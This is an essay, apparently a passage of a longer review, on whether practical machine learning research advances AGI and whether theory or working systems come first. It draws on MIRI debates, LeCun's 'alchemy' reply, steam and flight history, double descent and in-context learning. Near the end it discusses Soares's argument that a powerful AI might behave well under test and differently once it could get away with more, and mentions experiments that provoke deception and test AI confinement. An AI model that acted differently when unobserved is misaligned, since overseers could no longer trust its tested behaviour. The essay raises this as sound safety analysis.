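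Paul Christiano, a computer scientist who had taken part in MIRI's workshops, made a weaker claim. He thought machine learning might not be much more relevant to AGI than optimisation, learning theory, type theory or perhaps a dozen other fields. But he did not find it very plausible that progress on learning was failing to bring AGI closer in expectation, meaning on average across the possible outcomes. For example, if a decade of machine learning research has a 10% chance of bringing AGI forward by five years, and otherwise makes no difference, it brings AGI forward by half a year in expectation.

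Anyone who rejected Christiano's claim would have to think either that the research had no chance of helping or that its harms cancelled out the help. One such harm, described in the 2014 comment about smart cars, is that narrow projects could take talented people away from work on AGI. But even if Christiano was right, his claim gave someone who wanted to build AGI little reason to choose machine learning over the dozen other fields.

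### One algorithm per problem

Sinick replied to Christiano that the impressive applications of computers so far had combined brute-force computation with algorithms that people designed for each task. He compared this to the study of NP-complete problems, which include many scheduling and routing puzzles. A computer can check a proposed solution to one of these problems in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, but nobody knows a polynomial-time method for finding a solution in every case. For a problem of size n = 60, a method that takes n² steps needs 3,600, while one that tries all 2^n possibilities needs about 10^18.

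Researchers have often found fast methods that solve a particular NP-complete problem with very high probability or come close to the best solution. Sinick believed that these methods lost their speed when applied to other NP-complete problems, so researchers had to deal with each problem separately. Narrow AI seemed to him to have the same limitation, whereas people have, in some vague sense, a fast algorithm that works across many tasks. He also compared AI research at the time to proving great mathematical theorems one at a time, which is very different from creating an algorithm that could prove them all.

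Christiano knew of a counterexample. Suppose a host wants to seat guests at two tables so that as many pairs of enemies as possible sit apart. Each constraint is "local" because it involves only two guests. A computer can first solve an easier problem, assigning each guest a direction in a many-dimensional space instead of a table and making enemies' directions as far apart as possible. A "rounding scheme" then uses the directions to assign tables. In 2008 Prasad Raghavendra showed that a single scheme of this kind gives the best known guarantee for every problem where the goal is to satisfy as many local constraints as possible. If the unproven unique games conjecture is true, no fast method can do better.

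Sinick asked whether this was just a bundle of all the existing algorithms, and Christiano said it was a single scheme. Christiano expected the objection that constraint satisfaction is just another narrow task, but pointed out that someone could keep calling abilities narrow in this way up to human intelligence and beyond.

Another commenter offered a second counterexample. A computer can translate any NP-complete problem into a question about whether some choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true, run an off-the-shelf solver on the formula, and translate the answer back. A single program already seemed able to handle the whole class.

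Alex Mennen corrected this by pointing out that a right answer from the solver stays right when translated, but a nearly right answer may become far from right. Suppose a city with 1,000 crossings wants to post as few guards as possible so that every street has a guard on at least one end. No street can join two unguarded crossings, so the unguarded crossings also give an answer to a second problem, which is to choose as many crossings as possible with no two of them neighbours. If the minimum is 490 guards, the best answer to the second problem is the other 510 crossings. An approximate method that posts 980 guards uses only twice the minimum, but it leaves just 20 crossings where 510 were possible.

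The phrase "with very high probability" caused similar trouble. If a method has a 90% chance of success on every case of one problem, it has at least a 90% chance on cases translated from another. But a method that solves 90% of the cases and always fails on the rest might fail on every translated case. One commenter invented an NP-complete problem in which a string of zeros and ones is hard only if it begins with a certain number of zeros and then a one. For strings of 100 digits, the required start is ten zeros and a one, which occurs in one string out of 2,048. A program could therefore solve more than 99.9% of the strings without solving any of the hard ones.

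Christiano's counterexample still holds after these corrections. The rounding scheme is an approximate method, and people apply it to each problem without translating one problem into another. The reply about solvers still holds for exact answers, but nobody can guarantee that the solver will find one quickly. Much of the speed of practical programs also comes from problem-specific shortcuts. One participant had written a program for planning a salesman's route that found clusters of cities and moved each cluster as a unit, and he did not think such tricks would translate well.

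Sinick was wrong that every problem needs its own algorithm, but right that many good shortcuts work only on the problem they were made for. We can't tell from the mathematics whether machine learning methods are like those shortcuts or are more general. Steinhardt had more direct evidence, because his office-mate was building a program to interpret the meaning of sentences and had never taken a linguistics class. Steinhardt concluded that the methods people used tended to be fairly general, although they needed tuning for each task. He agreed that few systems worked across several domains, but suspected that this resulted from broader technical problems.

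His description fits language models quite well. According to *Large Language Models Are General But Not That General*, a laboratory that wants its model to do well in a particular programming language or a niche of healthcare may have to find or generate a lot of data and then clean it. To teach a model to use a web browser, developers may build many simulated environments for it to practise in.

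Dwarkesh Patel gives an example of this problem in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025). At a dinner, a biologist told him that her work had recently involved looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher there said this was a textbook problem and they could easily train a model for it. Patel replies that human workers are valuable because nobody has to build a training process for every small part of their job. In 2013 Sinick thought that people had to design a new algorithm for each task. Developers can now keep the algorithm and change only the data or the training environment. This is a great improvement, but some of the work still has to be done separately for each task.

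### Reusing the parts of a system

In October 2013, Yudkowsky, Steinhardt and Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, discussed some of these questions with Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, and Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. In the transcript, Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014), Muehlhauser says the easiest and fastest route to AGI is probably "some massive kluge of machine learning and narrow AI algorithms".

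Muehlhauser, who headed a theoretical institute, distinguished the fastest route to AGI from the safest one. Engineers who write autopilot software need guarantees about what it will do, so they use a different design from engineers who only want to solve a problem with as little effort as possible. He thought that people who planned for safety from the start would likewise build a very different AGI. Someone could therefore believe that machine learning was on the path to AGI and still decline to work on it.

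Amodei asked about a case in which Google, within ten or twenty years, builds a system that sees about as well as the human visual cortex and sells it for use in planes and robots. Yudkowsky asked whether it would work the way the brain does. He found it very plausible that most of the cortex does more or less the same thing, in which case a system that copied its method of seeing would be more likely to be good at other things too. Amodei replied that in practice nobody would know how close Google had come to the human method until they tried the system on something else.

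This is a strong argument for experiment, and it does not depend on how near AGI is. Two vision systems might get the same score even though only one uses a method that also works for language. If researchers can't tell which one by looking at the designs, they have to test both on language.

Yudkowsky had no objection to using a statistical learning algorithm that people understood fairly well in a safe AGI, at least at the level of power such algorithms had then. If someone had already built a big conglomerate of AI programs, he thought its individual pieces might be useful too. He doubted only that anyone could make the whole conglomerate safe after it was built.

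### Poe, Shannon and Deep Blue

In 2014 Nate Soares of MIRI defended the institute's theoretical work with an analogy to chess, which Yudkowsky had also used the year before. The analogy draws on an 1836 essay in which Edgar Allan Poe argued that a person must be hiding inside a chess-playing automaton. Poe was right, but one of his reasons was that no machine could play chess, because chess moves, unlike the steps of a calculation, do not follow necessarily from one another.

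Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, cleared up this confusion in 1950. In principle, a program can list every legal move, every reply to each of them, and so on until every line of play ends in a win, a draw or a loss. It then works backwards from these results, assuming that it will make its own best move on each of its turns and that the opponent will make the reply that is worst for the program. Suppose the program has two moves available. The first lets the opponent choose between a win and a loss for the program, so the program counts it as a loss. The second lets the opponent choose between a win and a draw for the program, so the program counts it as a draw and plays it.

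No real computer could finish this calculation for a whole game. If players have about 30 legal moves at each turn and a game lasts 80 turns, there are 30^80, or roughly 10^118, lines to examine. Deep Blue searched only part of the tree and estimated the value of the positions where it stopped. But Soares said that Shannon's solution was great progress over what Poe had known, and that it would have been difficult to design a practical chess program without the idea of a search tree. Yudkowsky went further, saying that someone who could not say how to play perfect chess with infinite computing power must be confused about either the game or the computation, and would have no hope of writing a program for a real machine. Soares thought that people were still confused about AGI in this way and needed better concepts.

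A critic on the forum asked what chess had to do with AGI, and preferred bridges and aircraft as examples. The critic argued that engineers knew the basic laws of physics but could not work out everything about materials or airflow from them, so they had to experiment alongside the theory. Soares agreed that experiments are necessary after the theory, to deal with such complications, and also before it, "to figure out which physics questions to ask". But he did not think the practical systems of 2014 were close enough to AGI for work on them to have a high chance of being relevant later.

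After this concession, the two agreed that theory needs experiments but disagreed about whether experiments with the machines of 2014 were the right ones. Soares accepted that a prototype AGI would be immensely valuable to safety researchers, but it might be a long time before anyone had one, and he thought it would be imprudent to neglect safety research until then. MIRI later described its task as daunting partly because there were no smarter-than-human machines to work with.

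The chess analogy works best for problems that someone can already state exactly. The rules of chess define a win, so Shannon knew what a perfect player would have to do before anyone could build even a weak one. Nobody has such a statement for general intelligence. Soares could answer that MIRI was looking for one. But the rules of chess gave Shannon his statement of the problem, so his example does not show that theorists can find one without working systems.

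Theorists also already had one candidate for an unbounded solution in AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that considers every program that could be producing what it observes. Another critic on the forum complained that practical AI looked nothing like this. The critic argued that researchers had found "a dizzying array of special purpose intelligences" and that the first superintelligence would probably be a patchwork of them, so a safety proof for an unbounded model might not apply to it.

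One reply to this kind of criticism was that researchers could connect theory to practice later. They could first design a safe AI around Solomonoff induction, an ideal method of prediction that no computer can carry out in full, and then ask how well a practical method such as deep learning could replace it. This suggestion was sensible, and it looks better now because pretraining trains models to predict. But it still needs a design that would be safe if its predictions were ideal.

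### What happened to the predictions

In 2013 Sinick asked Christiano whether it was plausible that the first AGI would come from filling in the details of existing research on neural networks or statistical inference. There is still no system that everyone accepts as AGI, so the question remains open. But the most general systems today are neural networks that descend from research already under way in 2013, so the answer now seems much closer to yes than most of Sinick's informants would have thought. His report that experts saw no promising programme may still have been accurate, because they could have failed to recognise one that already existed. This is roughly what he meant when he said that the useful advances might not be foreseeable.

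Yudkowsky did not foresee which advances would matter either. In a discussion some years later about what the success of OpenAI's GPT models showed, Richard Ngo asked him whether he had predicted, between about 2008 and 2015, what AI would be able to do before AGI arrived. Yudkowsky could not think of any such predictions and said that his view of the future did not generally allow him to know such things. He counted GPT as some evidence for Amodei's view, which he thought was close to Christiano's, because Amodei seemed to have made something like an advance prediction. Ngo remembered that Christiano had been optimistic about language in the summer of 2018, but did not know how far OpenAI's internal work on GPT-2 had got by then.

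Yudkowsky did not find this evidence decisive. He was not convinced that developers could get human-equivalent performance just by enlarging the GPT design to 3 × 10^14 parameters (adjustable weights) and training it on 10^13 samples. GPT-3 had about 1,700 times fewer parameters. The later gains do not show whether he was right, because developers have relied on new kinds of training as well as on size.

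His remark about the tiny fraction of papers has held up better. A few papers on narrow tasks turned out to matter a great deal, and most did not. The example of the ten ideas depended on such papers supplying everything that AGI needs, and that remains untested. Even if researchers found nine of the ideas quickly, they might have no idea how to look for the tenth.

Soares's claim about relevance is ambiguous. If by "practical work" he meant practical machine learning in general, he was wrong, because the attention mechanism that researchers were adding to translation networks in 2014 became the core of the transformer. But he was defending a programme of safety research, and may have meant only that experiments with the systems of the time would do little to make AGI safe. That claim is harder to test. Today's models give safety researchers something much closer to the prototype that Soares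 said would be so valuable, but until someone builds an AGI, nobody can check whether its makers needed the concepts that MIRI was looking for.

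## The view that working systems show which theoretical questions to ask

Even defenders of theory have accepted that researchers need some way to find out what to explain. Soares granted in 2014 that experiments come before theory as well as after it. Others think that practical machine learning already gives theorists something definite to explain, because working systems do things that nobody predicted.

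### The "alchemy" speech

Yann LeCun gave the best-known version of this view in December 2017, in reply to a speech at NIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Ali Rahimi, a researcher at Google, and Benjamin Recht had won the conference's "test of time" award for an older paper. In his acceptance speech, Rahimi said that machine learning had become "alchemy". According to Windows on Theory's *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018), he meant that the field increasingly relied on tricks that work well in practice but people understand very poorly. Synced (2017) reported that LeCun, who then ran AI research at Facebook, replied the next day that the comparison was "insulting" and "wrong".

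In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, LeCun agreed that understanding is good but argued that, in the history of technology, the artefact has almost always come before the theory. His examples were the telescope and optics, the steam engine and thermodynamics, the aeroplane and aerodynamics, radio and information theory, and the computer and computer science. His reason was that theorists, left to themselves, study simple phenomena and take up a complex one only when it has some practical importance.

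LeCun thought the opposite attitude had already harmed his own field. A program trains a neural network by looking for the weights that minimize a measure of error called the loss. If the loss is convex, it is shaped like a bowl, and a program that keeps going downhill will reach the bottom. A neural network's loss has many hollows, and nobody could guarantee that training would end in a good one. According to LeCun, researchers therefore abandoned neural networks for more than ten years, even though the networks worked, and turned to methods that came with proofs. He compared these researchers to someone who looks for lost keys under a streetlight despite knowing he dropped them elsewhere.

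This is better evidence than the telescope example because it concerns machine learning itself and shows the harm a preference for theory can do. However, LeCun was not a neutral witness, since he had worked on neural networks throughout those years. Slow computers and small datasets probably also discouraged people from working on them.

Rahimi and LeCun disagreed less than the word "alchemy" suggests. Rahimi, in *Response to Yann LeCun*, wrote that alchemical approaches are important because they speed people up and fix immediate problems. He wanted experienced engineers to pass on what they knew through simple experiments and theorems, because their work looked like magic to newcomers. He did not think more mathematics would help much. Rahimi and Recht (2017), in *An Addendum to Alchemy*, added that better experiments were the most important part of rigour to them. They wanted controlled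 experiments like those of physicists, and complained that empiricism had come to mean beating benchmarks or trying things until they work.

One of their examples is a network whose training failed after a change in the way a computer rounded numbers. Rahimi had presented the failure as a sign that the training algorithm was fragile, but a colleague then found the cause. The algorithm, called Adam, keeps a running average of the squared slope of the loss. At step t it divides this average by 1 − β^t, where β is a setting that engineers usually leave at 0.999. At the first step the divisor should have been 0.001, but the new rounding turned 0.999 into 1, which made the divisor zero. The failure came from an ordinary software bug and raised no theoretical question.

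Another failure did raise a theoretical question. Rahimi and Recht reported that changing the order in which a computer adds up numbers could lead training to a very different solution. The order matters because computers round as they go. A machine that keeps three significant digits and adds 4 to 1,000 twice gets 1,000, but if it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,010. Such tiny differences should not matter much, so theorists have reason to ask why they sometimes do. An engineer who only wanted a higher benchmark score could have worked around both failures without learning that only this one raised a theoretical question.

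Working systems supply puzzles, but someone has to run experiments that separate the possible causes before a puzzle becomes a good theoretical question. LeCun did not make this qualification. He has continued to object to the comparison with alchemy. According to VentureBeat's *Even OpenAI's Ilya Sutskever calls deep learning alchemy*, he later posted that it was "funny" how people who credit theory with magical properties dismiss engineering and empirical science as alchemy.

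### The case against theory without experiment

In the LessWrong post *Leaving LessWrong for a more rational life* (2015), the organiser of a reading group on Yudkowsky's essays similarly accused the site's members of drawing firm conclusions about AI from analogies and thought experiments. One such analogy is that people could no more predict a superintelligence than a chimpanzee could predict a person. The organiser replied that physicists reason successfully about eleven-dimensional space, which nobody can picture, so people might be able to reason about a superintelligence too.

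The post uses asteroid research as its model of good practice. When scientists realised that an asteroid might hit the Earth, they listed what they did not know and set out to measure it. They built telescopes to find the orbits, sent probes to learn what asteroids are made of, and fired high-speed projectiles to study impact damage. The post proposes that AI researchers do the same, for example by testing how well people can keep an AI system confined and how much this depends on the system's design.

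One of the first replies pointed out that this was itself an argument by analogy, since it assumed that what worked for asteroids would work for AI. The two cases also differ in that astronomers could observe asteroids, while nobody in 2015 had an AGI to study. The post's proposal therefore depends on whether the systems that existed then were similar enough to AGI, which Soares doubted.

Participants then discussed whether a thought experiment should ever change anyone's beliefs. The organiser said no, arguing that Einstein's thought experiments had helped readers notice that they were confused, but that real experiments were needed to prove him right. Another participant objected that anyone who picks out a hypothesis as worth testing has already judged it more likely than most. This seems right. If a laboratory can run ten experiments and there are ten thousand possible explanations, someone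 has to shorten the list by thinking before the first experiment.

A broader argument for experiment is that few fields in intellectual history have got far without a steady supply of new evidence, partly because long chains of reasoning are fragile. If a theorist gets each step right 95% of the time, a chain of twenty steps is sound about 36% of the time, and a chain of a hundred less than 1% of the time. Experiments along the way catch some errors before anyone builds on them. Where nobody can run such experiments, scholars tend to divide into schools that elaborate their founders' ideas for decades without settling anything, as happened in much of early psychology.

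Mathematics is an exception, since mathematicians have made progress for centuries with few experiments by checking each step of one another's proofs. The argument is therefore weak against the theorems in Yudkowsky's work on self-modifying systems, but much stronger against the claim that those theorems describe what a real AI will do, because nobody can prove that claim.

### Did the machines come first?

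The steam engine is the best of LeCun's historical examples. Thomas Newcomen built his first successful engine in 1712 to pump water out of a mine, and Sadi Carnot published the founding work of thermodynamics in 1824. Newcomen owed something to science, because his engine used air pressure to push a piston into a cylinder where steam had condensed, and experimenters had studied air pressure since the 1640s. But nobody at the time had a theory of how heat produces work.

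The engines also gave Carnot his question. He asked how much work an engine could possibly get from a given amount of heat, which was of little interest to anyone until people had engines and coal bills. In its modern form his answer is that the highest possible efficiency is

1 − T_cold / T_hot

with both temperatures measured from absolute zero. For a boiler at 100°C and a condenser at 20°C this is 1 − 293/373, or about 21%. Newcomen's engines managed around 1%. The formula contains nothing about the engine's design or the fluid inside it, so engineers learned that they could raise the limit with hotter steam but not by replacing the steam with alcohol vapour.

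The computer is a much weaker example. Alan Turing described a universal computing machine in 1936 while working on a problem in logic, and Konrad Zuse finished the first working programmable computer in 1941. The central idea of computer science therefore came before the working machine, although the academic discipline came later, as LeCun said.

Flight is a mixed case, because the Wright brothers started with a theory of lift that was partly wrong. According to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission's *The Wright Story*, they designed their first gliders with the accepted formula:

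L = C × k × S × V²

Here L is the lift, S is the area of the wings and V is the speed of the air. C is a lift coefficient that depends on the wing's shape and its angle to the wind. The brothers took its values from tables by Otto Lilienthal, a German glider pilot. Finally, k is Smeaton's coefficient of air pressure, which was supposed to be 0.005. Others had worked out this value from John Smeaton's 1759 paper on windmills and water wheels, as the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission explains.

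The gliders produced less lift than the formula predicted. The brothers had designed their 1901 glider to lift its own 100 pounds and a 150-pound pilot in a 15-mile-an-hour wind, with the wings at 5 degrees to the wind. According to NASA, it could barely lift itself, even at a much steeper angle. From their measurements of kites and gliders, the brothers concluded that k was about 0.0033, close to NASA's modern value of 0.00326. Lift is proportional to k, so the accepted value of 0.005 overestimated lift by about 52%. If this had been the only error, a glider designed to lift 250 pounds would have lifted 165.

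The real shortfall was larger. According to NASA, the 1901 glider developed only a third of the predicted lift, which would be about 83 pounds instead of 250. Correcting k still left a factor of two unexplained. The brothers began to doubt Lilienthal's tables as well, and in the autumn of 1901 they built a wind tunnel to measure lift coefficients. Accounts differ about what the tunnel showed. *Kitty Hawk in a Box* credits it with exposing the error in Smeaton's coefficient and says Lilienthal's tables were largely correct. If they were, the remaining gap may have arisen because the brothers had applied his figures to wings of a different shape.

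The Wrights therefore worked on the theory themselves before they had a working aeroplane. They had a formula of the right form, and they learned which numbers to check when a machine built with it failed. Engineers had used Smeaton's coefficient for well over a century, but its error of 52% matters much more for flight than for windmills.

Theory and laboratory discoveries came before the nuclear reactor. Leo Szilard thought of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933, before anyone knew of a reaction that could sustain one. In December 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found that uranium produced barium when they bombarded it with neutrons, and within weeks Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch had explained that the uranium nucleus was splitting. In 1939 several groups showed that each split releases further neutrons. Enrico Fermi's team started the first reactor, in Chicago, in December 1942.

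Whether theory or a working machine comes first depends largely on whether a half-working machine is useful. Newcomen's engine wasted nearly all of its fuel, but coal was cheap at a coal mine, and even an inefficient pump could keep a shaft from flooding. He and his successors could see each improvement and sell it. A chain reaction, by contrast, has a threshold. If 1,000 nuclei split and each split causes on average 0.99 others, the reaction has died out after a thousand generations. If each causes 1.01 others, there are about 21 million splits in the thousandth generation. A tinkerer who stacked uranium and graphite without a theory would have seen nothing happen until he reached the threshold. Fermi's team did test smaller piles, but they needed theory to work out from the measurements how a bigger one would behave.

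By this standard, present machine learning is much more like steam. Engineers can use a benchmark to see that a network that labels 60% of images correctly is better than one that labels 50%, so they can make progress without knowing why their changes help. Nobody knows whether every step towards general intelligence will bring a measurable improvement like this. If general intelligence requires several abilities that achieve little until all of them are present, experimenters might add one, see no improvement, and drop it.

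LeCun's list also leaves out projects that never produced a working artefact. For centuries inventors tried to build perpetual motion machines, and after each failure the solution seemed to be a better wheel or a stronger magnet. They did not learn the right question from their machines. Thermodynamics, which came from the study of working engines, explained why all perpetual motion machines had to fail.

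### Why very large networks did not overfit

Machine learning has raised new theoretical questions, much as the steam engine did. For decades, statistics textbooks warned against models with too many parameters. A model with too few parameters misses real patterns in the data, while one with too many overfits, meaning that it also learns chance patterns in its training data and does worse on new data. A model's error on new data, called its test error, should therefore fall and then rise as the model grows.

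Engineers nevertheless kept building networks with far more parameters than training examples, and these networks did well on new data. In 2016 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues tested one possible explanation, that the networks were somehow too limited to memorise their data. They gave training images random labels, and standard networks learned the labels almost perfectly. Since the networks could memorise random labels, something else had to explain why they did well on new images when trained with true ones. Rahimi asked for simple experiments of this kind a year later.

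In 2018 Mikhail Belkin and three colleagues described a pattern they called double descent. As a model grows, its test error first falls and then rises, as in the textbook account, and peaks when the model is just large enough to fit its training data exactly. As the model grows further, the error falls again, sometimes below its earlier minimum.

Statisticians can work out the simplest case exactly. Suppose a linear model with p parameters learns from n examples, and the correct answers contain random noise with a variance of 1. The inputs are independent and normally distributed, also with a variance of 1. If several settings of the parameters fit the data equally well, the program picks the one with the smallest values. The average test error that the noise causes is

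p / (n − p − 1) if p is less than n − 1

n / (p − n − 1) if p is greater than n + 1

With 100 examples, the noise adds 0.11 to the error of a model with 10 parameters, 10 to that of a model with 90, and 98 to that of a model with 98. The added error is 100 with 102 parameters, then falls to 11 with 110 and 0.11 with 1,000.

Test error peaks when a model has about as many parameters as examples because it then has only one way to fit them all, noise included, and this may require very large parameter values. A larger model can fit the same examples in infinitely many ways, and the program picks the one with the smallest values. Larger models are not always better, however, because noise causes only part of the test error, and in this example a model with more parameters than data also misses some of the real pattern.

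A stranger consequence of the same formulas is that more training data can increase a model's error. If a model has 110 parameters, increasing its training data from 50 examples to 100 raises the error due to noise from 0.85 to 11. In 2019, researchers at Harvard and OpenAI reported that more data could make some deep networks worse too.

The textbook question was how many parameters a model can have before it overfits. Researchers now ask why training tends to find parameter settings that also work on new data, when many settings would fit the training data. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) describes the same change more generally. Classical theory gave clean guarantees for simple, convex models, but it cannot explain why neural networks learn as well as they do.

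Physicists who studied simple learning models had found similar peaks around 1990, but few machine learning researchers took much notice until they had large networks that did not fit the textbook account. This supports LeCun's claim about what theorists find interesting, and suggests that people can also learn from practice which existing theory deserves attention.

### Learning without changing the weights

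The success of in-context learning raised the question of what counts as learning. Researchers usually describe learning as a change to a network's weights, which implies that a network stops learning when its training ends. In-context learning, such as the few-shot learning that OpenAI reported for GPT-3 in 2020, did not fit this description because it happens after training, while the weights stay fixed. Researchers had earlier deliberately trained networks to do something similar by giving them many small tasks in turn, but it was surprising that training on ordinary text could produce so much of this ability.

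Cheng (2026) points out in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* that in 1948 Claude Shannon used next-letter prediction to measure the information in English. According to Cheng, no theory in the next 72 years predicted that large-scale training on this task would produce reasoning and conversation.

The discovery prompted researchers to ask whether the model learns from the examples or only recognises a task it saw in training. In 2022 Sewon Min and colleagues gave models examples with randomly chosen labels, and found that this barely hurt performance on a range of classification tasks. That suggests recognition, since a model that was learning from the labels should have done much worse. In the same year, however, Shivam Garg and colleagues trained small transformers on lists of inputs and outputs from randomly chosen linear functions. Given examples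 from a function they had not seen in training, the transformers predicted its next output about as well as least squares, a standard statistical method. They must therefore have used the examples. Both kinds of in-context learning seem to exist.

In 2022, Johannes von Oswald and colleagues showed how a model with fixed weights could learn from examples in its prompt. Suppose a prompt contains the pairs (1, 3) and (2, 6), followed by the number 4. An ordinary program might fit a rule of the form y = wx. It starts with w = 0 and takes one step of gradient descent, the usual training method, which moves w in the direction that reduces the error fastest. With a step size of 0.4, the new w is 0.4 × (1 × 3 + 2 × 6) / 2 = 3, so the program predicts 3 × 4 = 12.

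A simplified version of the transformer's attention mechanism gets the same result without storing w. It multiplies the new input by each earlier one, which gives 4 × 1 = 4 and 4 × 2 = 8. It then scales these products by 0.2, to 0.8 and 1.6, and uses them to weight the earlier outputs to get 0.8 × 3 + 1.6 × 6 = 12. This calculation amounts to a step of training, even though the network's own weights do not change. How far large language models work this way on real text is still uncertain.

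Researchers used to ask mainly how a training algorithm should change a network's weights for it to learn a new task. They now also ask what learning procedures a network acquires while it learns to predict text. The newer question is more relevant to AGI than double descent is, because Wang, Goertzel and others define general intelligence partly as the ability to learn new things. GPT-3 is therefore the best example so far of a practical system that led theorists to a question about general intelligence.

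### Questions that are easy to test

LeCun used the image of the streetlight against people who study only what they can prove, but a defender of theory used it against experimenters in the 2015 LessWrong discussion. The reply in *Leaving LessWrong for a more rational life* argued that people who insist on experiments may choose questions that look easy to test and ignore important ones that are hard to test. They may also run experiments where theory works better, for example by checking a conjecture about prime numbers case by case. And experiments do not show which hypotheses are worth testing.

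Both complaints can be correct, because they concern different kinds of convenience. A researcher can test double descent by training a few dozen networks of different sizes, but nobody can so easily test whether a powerful AI would still behave well if people could no longer switch it off. If careers depend on publishing clear results, more people will study double descent, whether or not it is important.

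The same defender of theory thought that AI safety resembled cryptography, where theoretical work has been successful. The comparison also fits Rahimi's complaint, since Windows on Theory likens cryptography before Claude Shannon and before Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman to alchemy. Even if every codebreaker a code-maker knew failed to break his cipher, the enemy might employ a better one. Experiments are much less informative when the failure that matters depends on an intelligent opponent who is not part of the test.

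A more serious objection is that people can build working systems without learning much from them. In *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*, Soares (2023, posting as So8res) argued that AI used to be a science because its researchers were trying to understand how minds work. They failed, and in his view most of their successors have stopped trying and instead train enormous networks on enormous amounts of data. He thought the fastest way to more powerful systems would probably continue to reveal little about how they work. He made an exception for interpretability researchers, who study the insides of trained networks, but thought they had only begun.

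If Soares is right, LeCun's history may be a poor guide. Carnot could learn from steam engines partly because he could see how their parts moved. Cheng quotes interpretability researchers at Anthropic, who said it was as if they understood aviation at the level of the Wright brothers but were already flying 747s.

The first reply to Soares was that it is odd to say AI became less scientific once researchers had working systems to study. It also described how the Wrights followed the accepted theory until their gliders showed that some of it was wrong, and then collected better data. This answers Soares only in part. The Wrights had to measure lift in order to fly, whereas the developer of a language model can often improve it by adding data and computing power, without a better explanation of how it works. But people like Garg and von Oswald, who do want an explanation, can then study the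 model. Soares is right that builders no longer need to understand their systems to improve them, but it does not follow that nobody can understand them.

Soares also doubted that experiments on weaker systems could establish what a very powerful one would do. He compared them to testing whether Bob would abuse power as a country's dictator by first making him pretend dictator of a small town. Bob may behave perfectly there because the townspeople can still throw him out, and he will not face the real temptation until he commands the army. Similarly, a powerful AI might behave differently once it could get away with more. To connect the two situations, people would need a theory of how the system thinks, and that theory would have to work the first time. Soares cited Newtonian mechanics as a warning, because it made excellent predictions at ordinary speeds and the few signs that it would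 fail near the speed of light were easy to overlook.

Experimenters can reply that they would at least have something to build such a theory from. They can provoke the failures people fear, such as deception, in systems too weak to do much harm, and study how those failures begin. But Bob's case limits how much these experiments can prove. A test is safe because the system lacks some dangerous option, so the test can't show what the system would do if it had that option.

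Steam power, LeCun's best example, also offers an argument for theory. Engineers could make a boiler work long before they could make it safe. More than a thousand people died when the boilers of the steamboat *Sultana* exploded on the Mississippi in 1865, a century and a half after Newcomen's engine. Engineers needed, among other things, a way to calculate how strong a boiler had to be. The stress in the wall of a cylindrical boiler is roughly the pressure times the radius, divided by the thickness of the wall. At 100 pounds per square inch, a boiler with a radius of 24 inches and a quarter-inch wall has a stress of 100 × 24 / 0.25, or 9,600 pounds per square inch. With this formula, an engineer can work out before building a boiler that one twice as wide needs a wall twice as thick.

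However, that formula describes metal under strain and has nothing to do with Carnot's limit. A theory that explains why a machine works may not be the one that makes it safe. Experiments, inspections and laws also made boilers safer. In the 1830s, for instance, the US government funded the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia to investigate boiler explosions. Safe steam power required theory, but people also learned from a long record of explosions, and they would much rather avoid a similar record with AGI.

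### Will theory catch up?

Two papers from early 2026 disagree about whether practice will stay ahead of theory. In March, Cheng claimed that, for systems like language models, practice "necessarily precedes theory, and may permanently outpace it". In April, Simon and colleagues claimed that a scientific theory of deep learning is already emerging.

Cheng's main argument is by contradiction. Suppose a set of rules that people could read described everything a language model does. Those rules would amount to an expert system, a program that applies if-then rules, usually gathered by interviewing experts. But expert systems have always been weaker than language models, so no such set of rules can exist. Cheng concludes that the valuable abilities of a language model are exactly those nobody can explain. He illustrates this with Cook Ding, a butcher in an ancient Chinese text. The best angle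 for the butcher's wrist depends on the gap between the bones, the sharpness of the blade and the force of the last cut. Each of these depends on the others, and no manual could list every combination.

The proof does not work. The rules people wrote by hand in the 1980s were weaker than a language model, but other sets of rules might not be, including any that researchers one day extract from a trained network. If "readable" means short enough for a person to take in, the conclusion is probably true but much less interesting, because even rules written by people, such as the tax code, can be too long for that. An explanation also need not be a complete list of rules. A physicist can explain why a gas presses harder on its container when heated without predicting where any one molecule will go.

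This last kind of explanation is what Simon and colleagues want. They call it "learning mechanics" and expect it to predict broad statistics of training, such as a network's average error. They see grounds for optimism in the fact that nothing about training is hidden. In its basic form each step follows the equation

θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η∇L(θ(t))

where θ(t) stands for all the network's weights at step t, L is the loss, ∇L is its slope and η is the size of the step. Researchers can record every one of these quantities, and can repeat a run with one thing changed, which astronomers cannot do with a galaxy. In their view the difficulty is that millions or billions of weights affect one another at once.

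Part of their evidence comes from simple cases that can be solved exactly, such as the linear model above. They also point to limits that make the mathematics easier, such as imaginary networks of infinite width, and to simple empirical laws that relate a network's size and data to its error. In practice, developers can tune the settings of a small network and carry them over to a large one, and can use the empirical laws to decide how to allocate their computing power. Simon and colleagues still admit that engineers found most training methods by trial and error and use little theory in their daily work.

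They compare their subject to the theories that followed steam engines and aeroplanes, so they agree with LeCun and Cheng that practice came first. Double descent supports their view that theory can follow, because within a few years of Belkin's paper, theorists had exact results for simple models that reproduced the peak and the second fall. Cheng's claim is more plausible for particular abilities. No one derived GPT-3's in-context learning from the equation above, and people proposed explanations only after seeing it.

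Even a complete learning mechanics would be a theory of how networks train, not a theory of general intelligence. It might predict the average error of a network ten times larger than any that exists without predicting whether that network could learn a new job from a week's experience.

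## Which methods built for narrow tasks became parts of more general systems

Practical machine learning can also contribute to AGI more directly, if people reuse its methods in a more general system. No AGI exists yet to study, so LLMs are the best available example. Many of their main parts first appeared in papers on narrower problems, such as translating French or labelling photographs.

### Attention and the transformer

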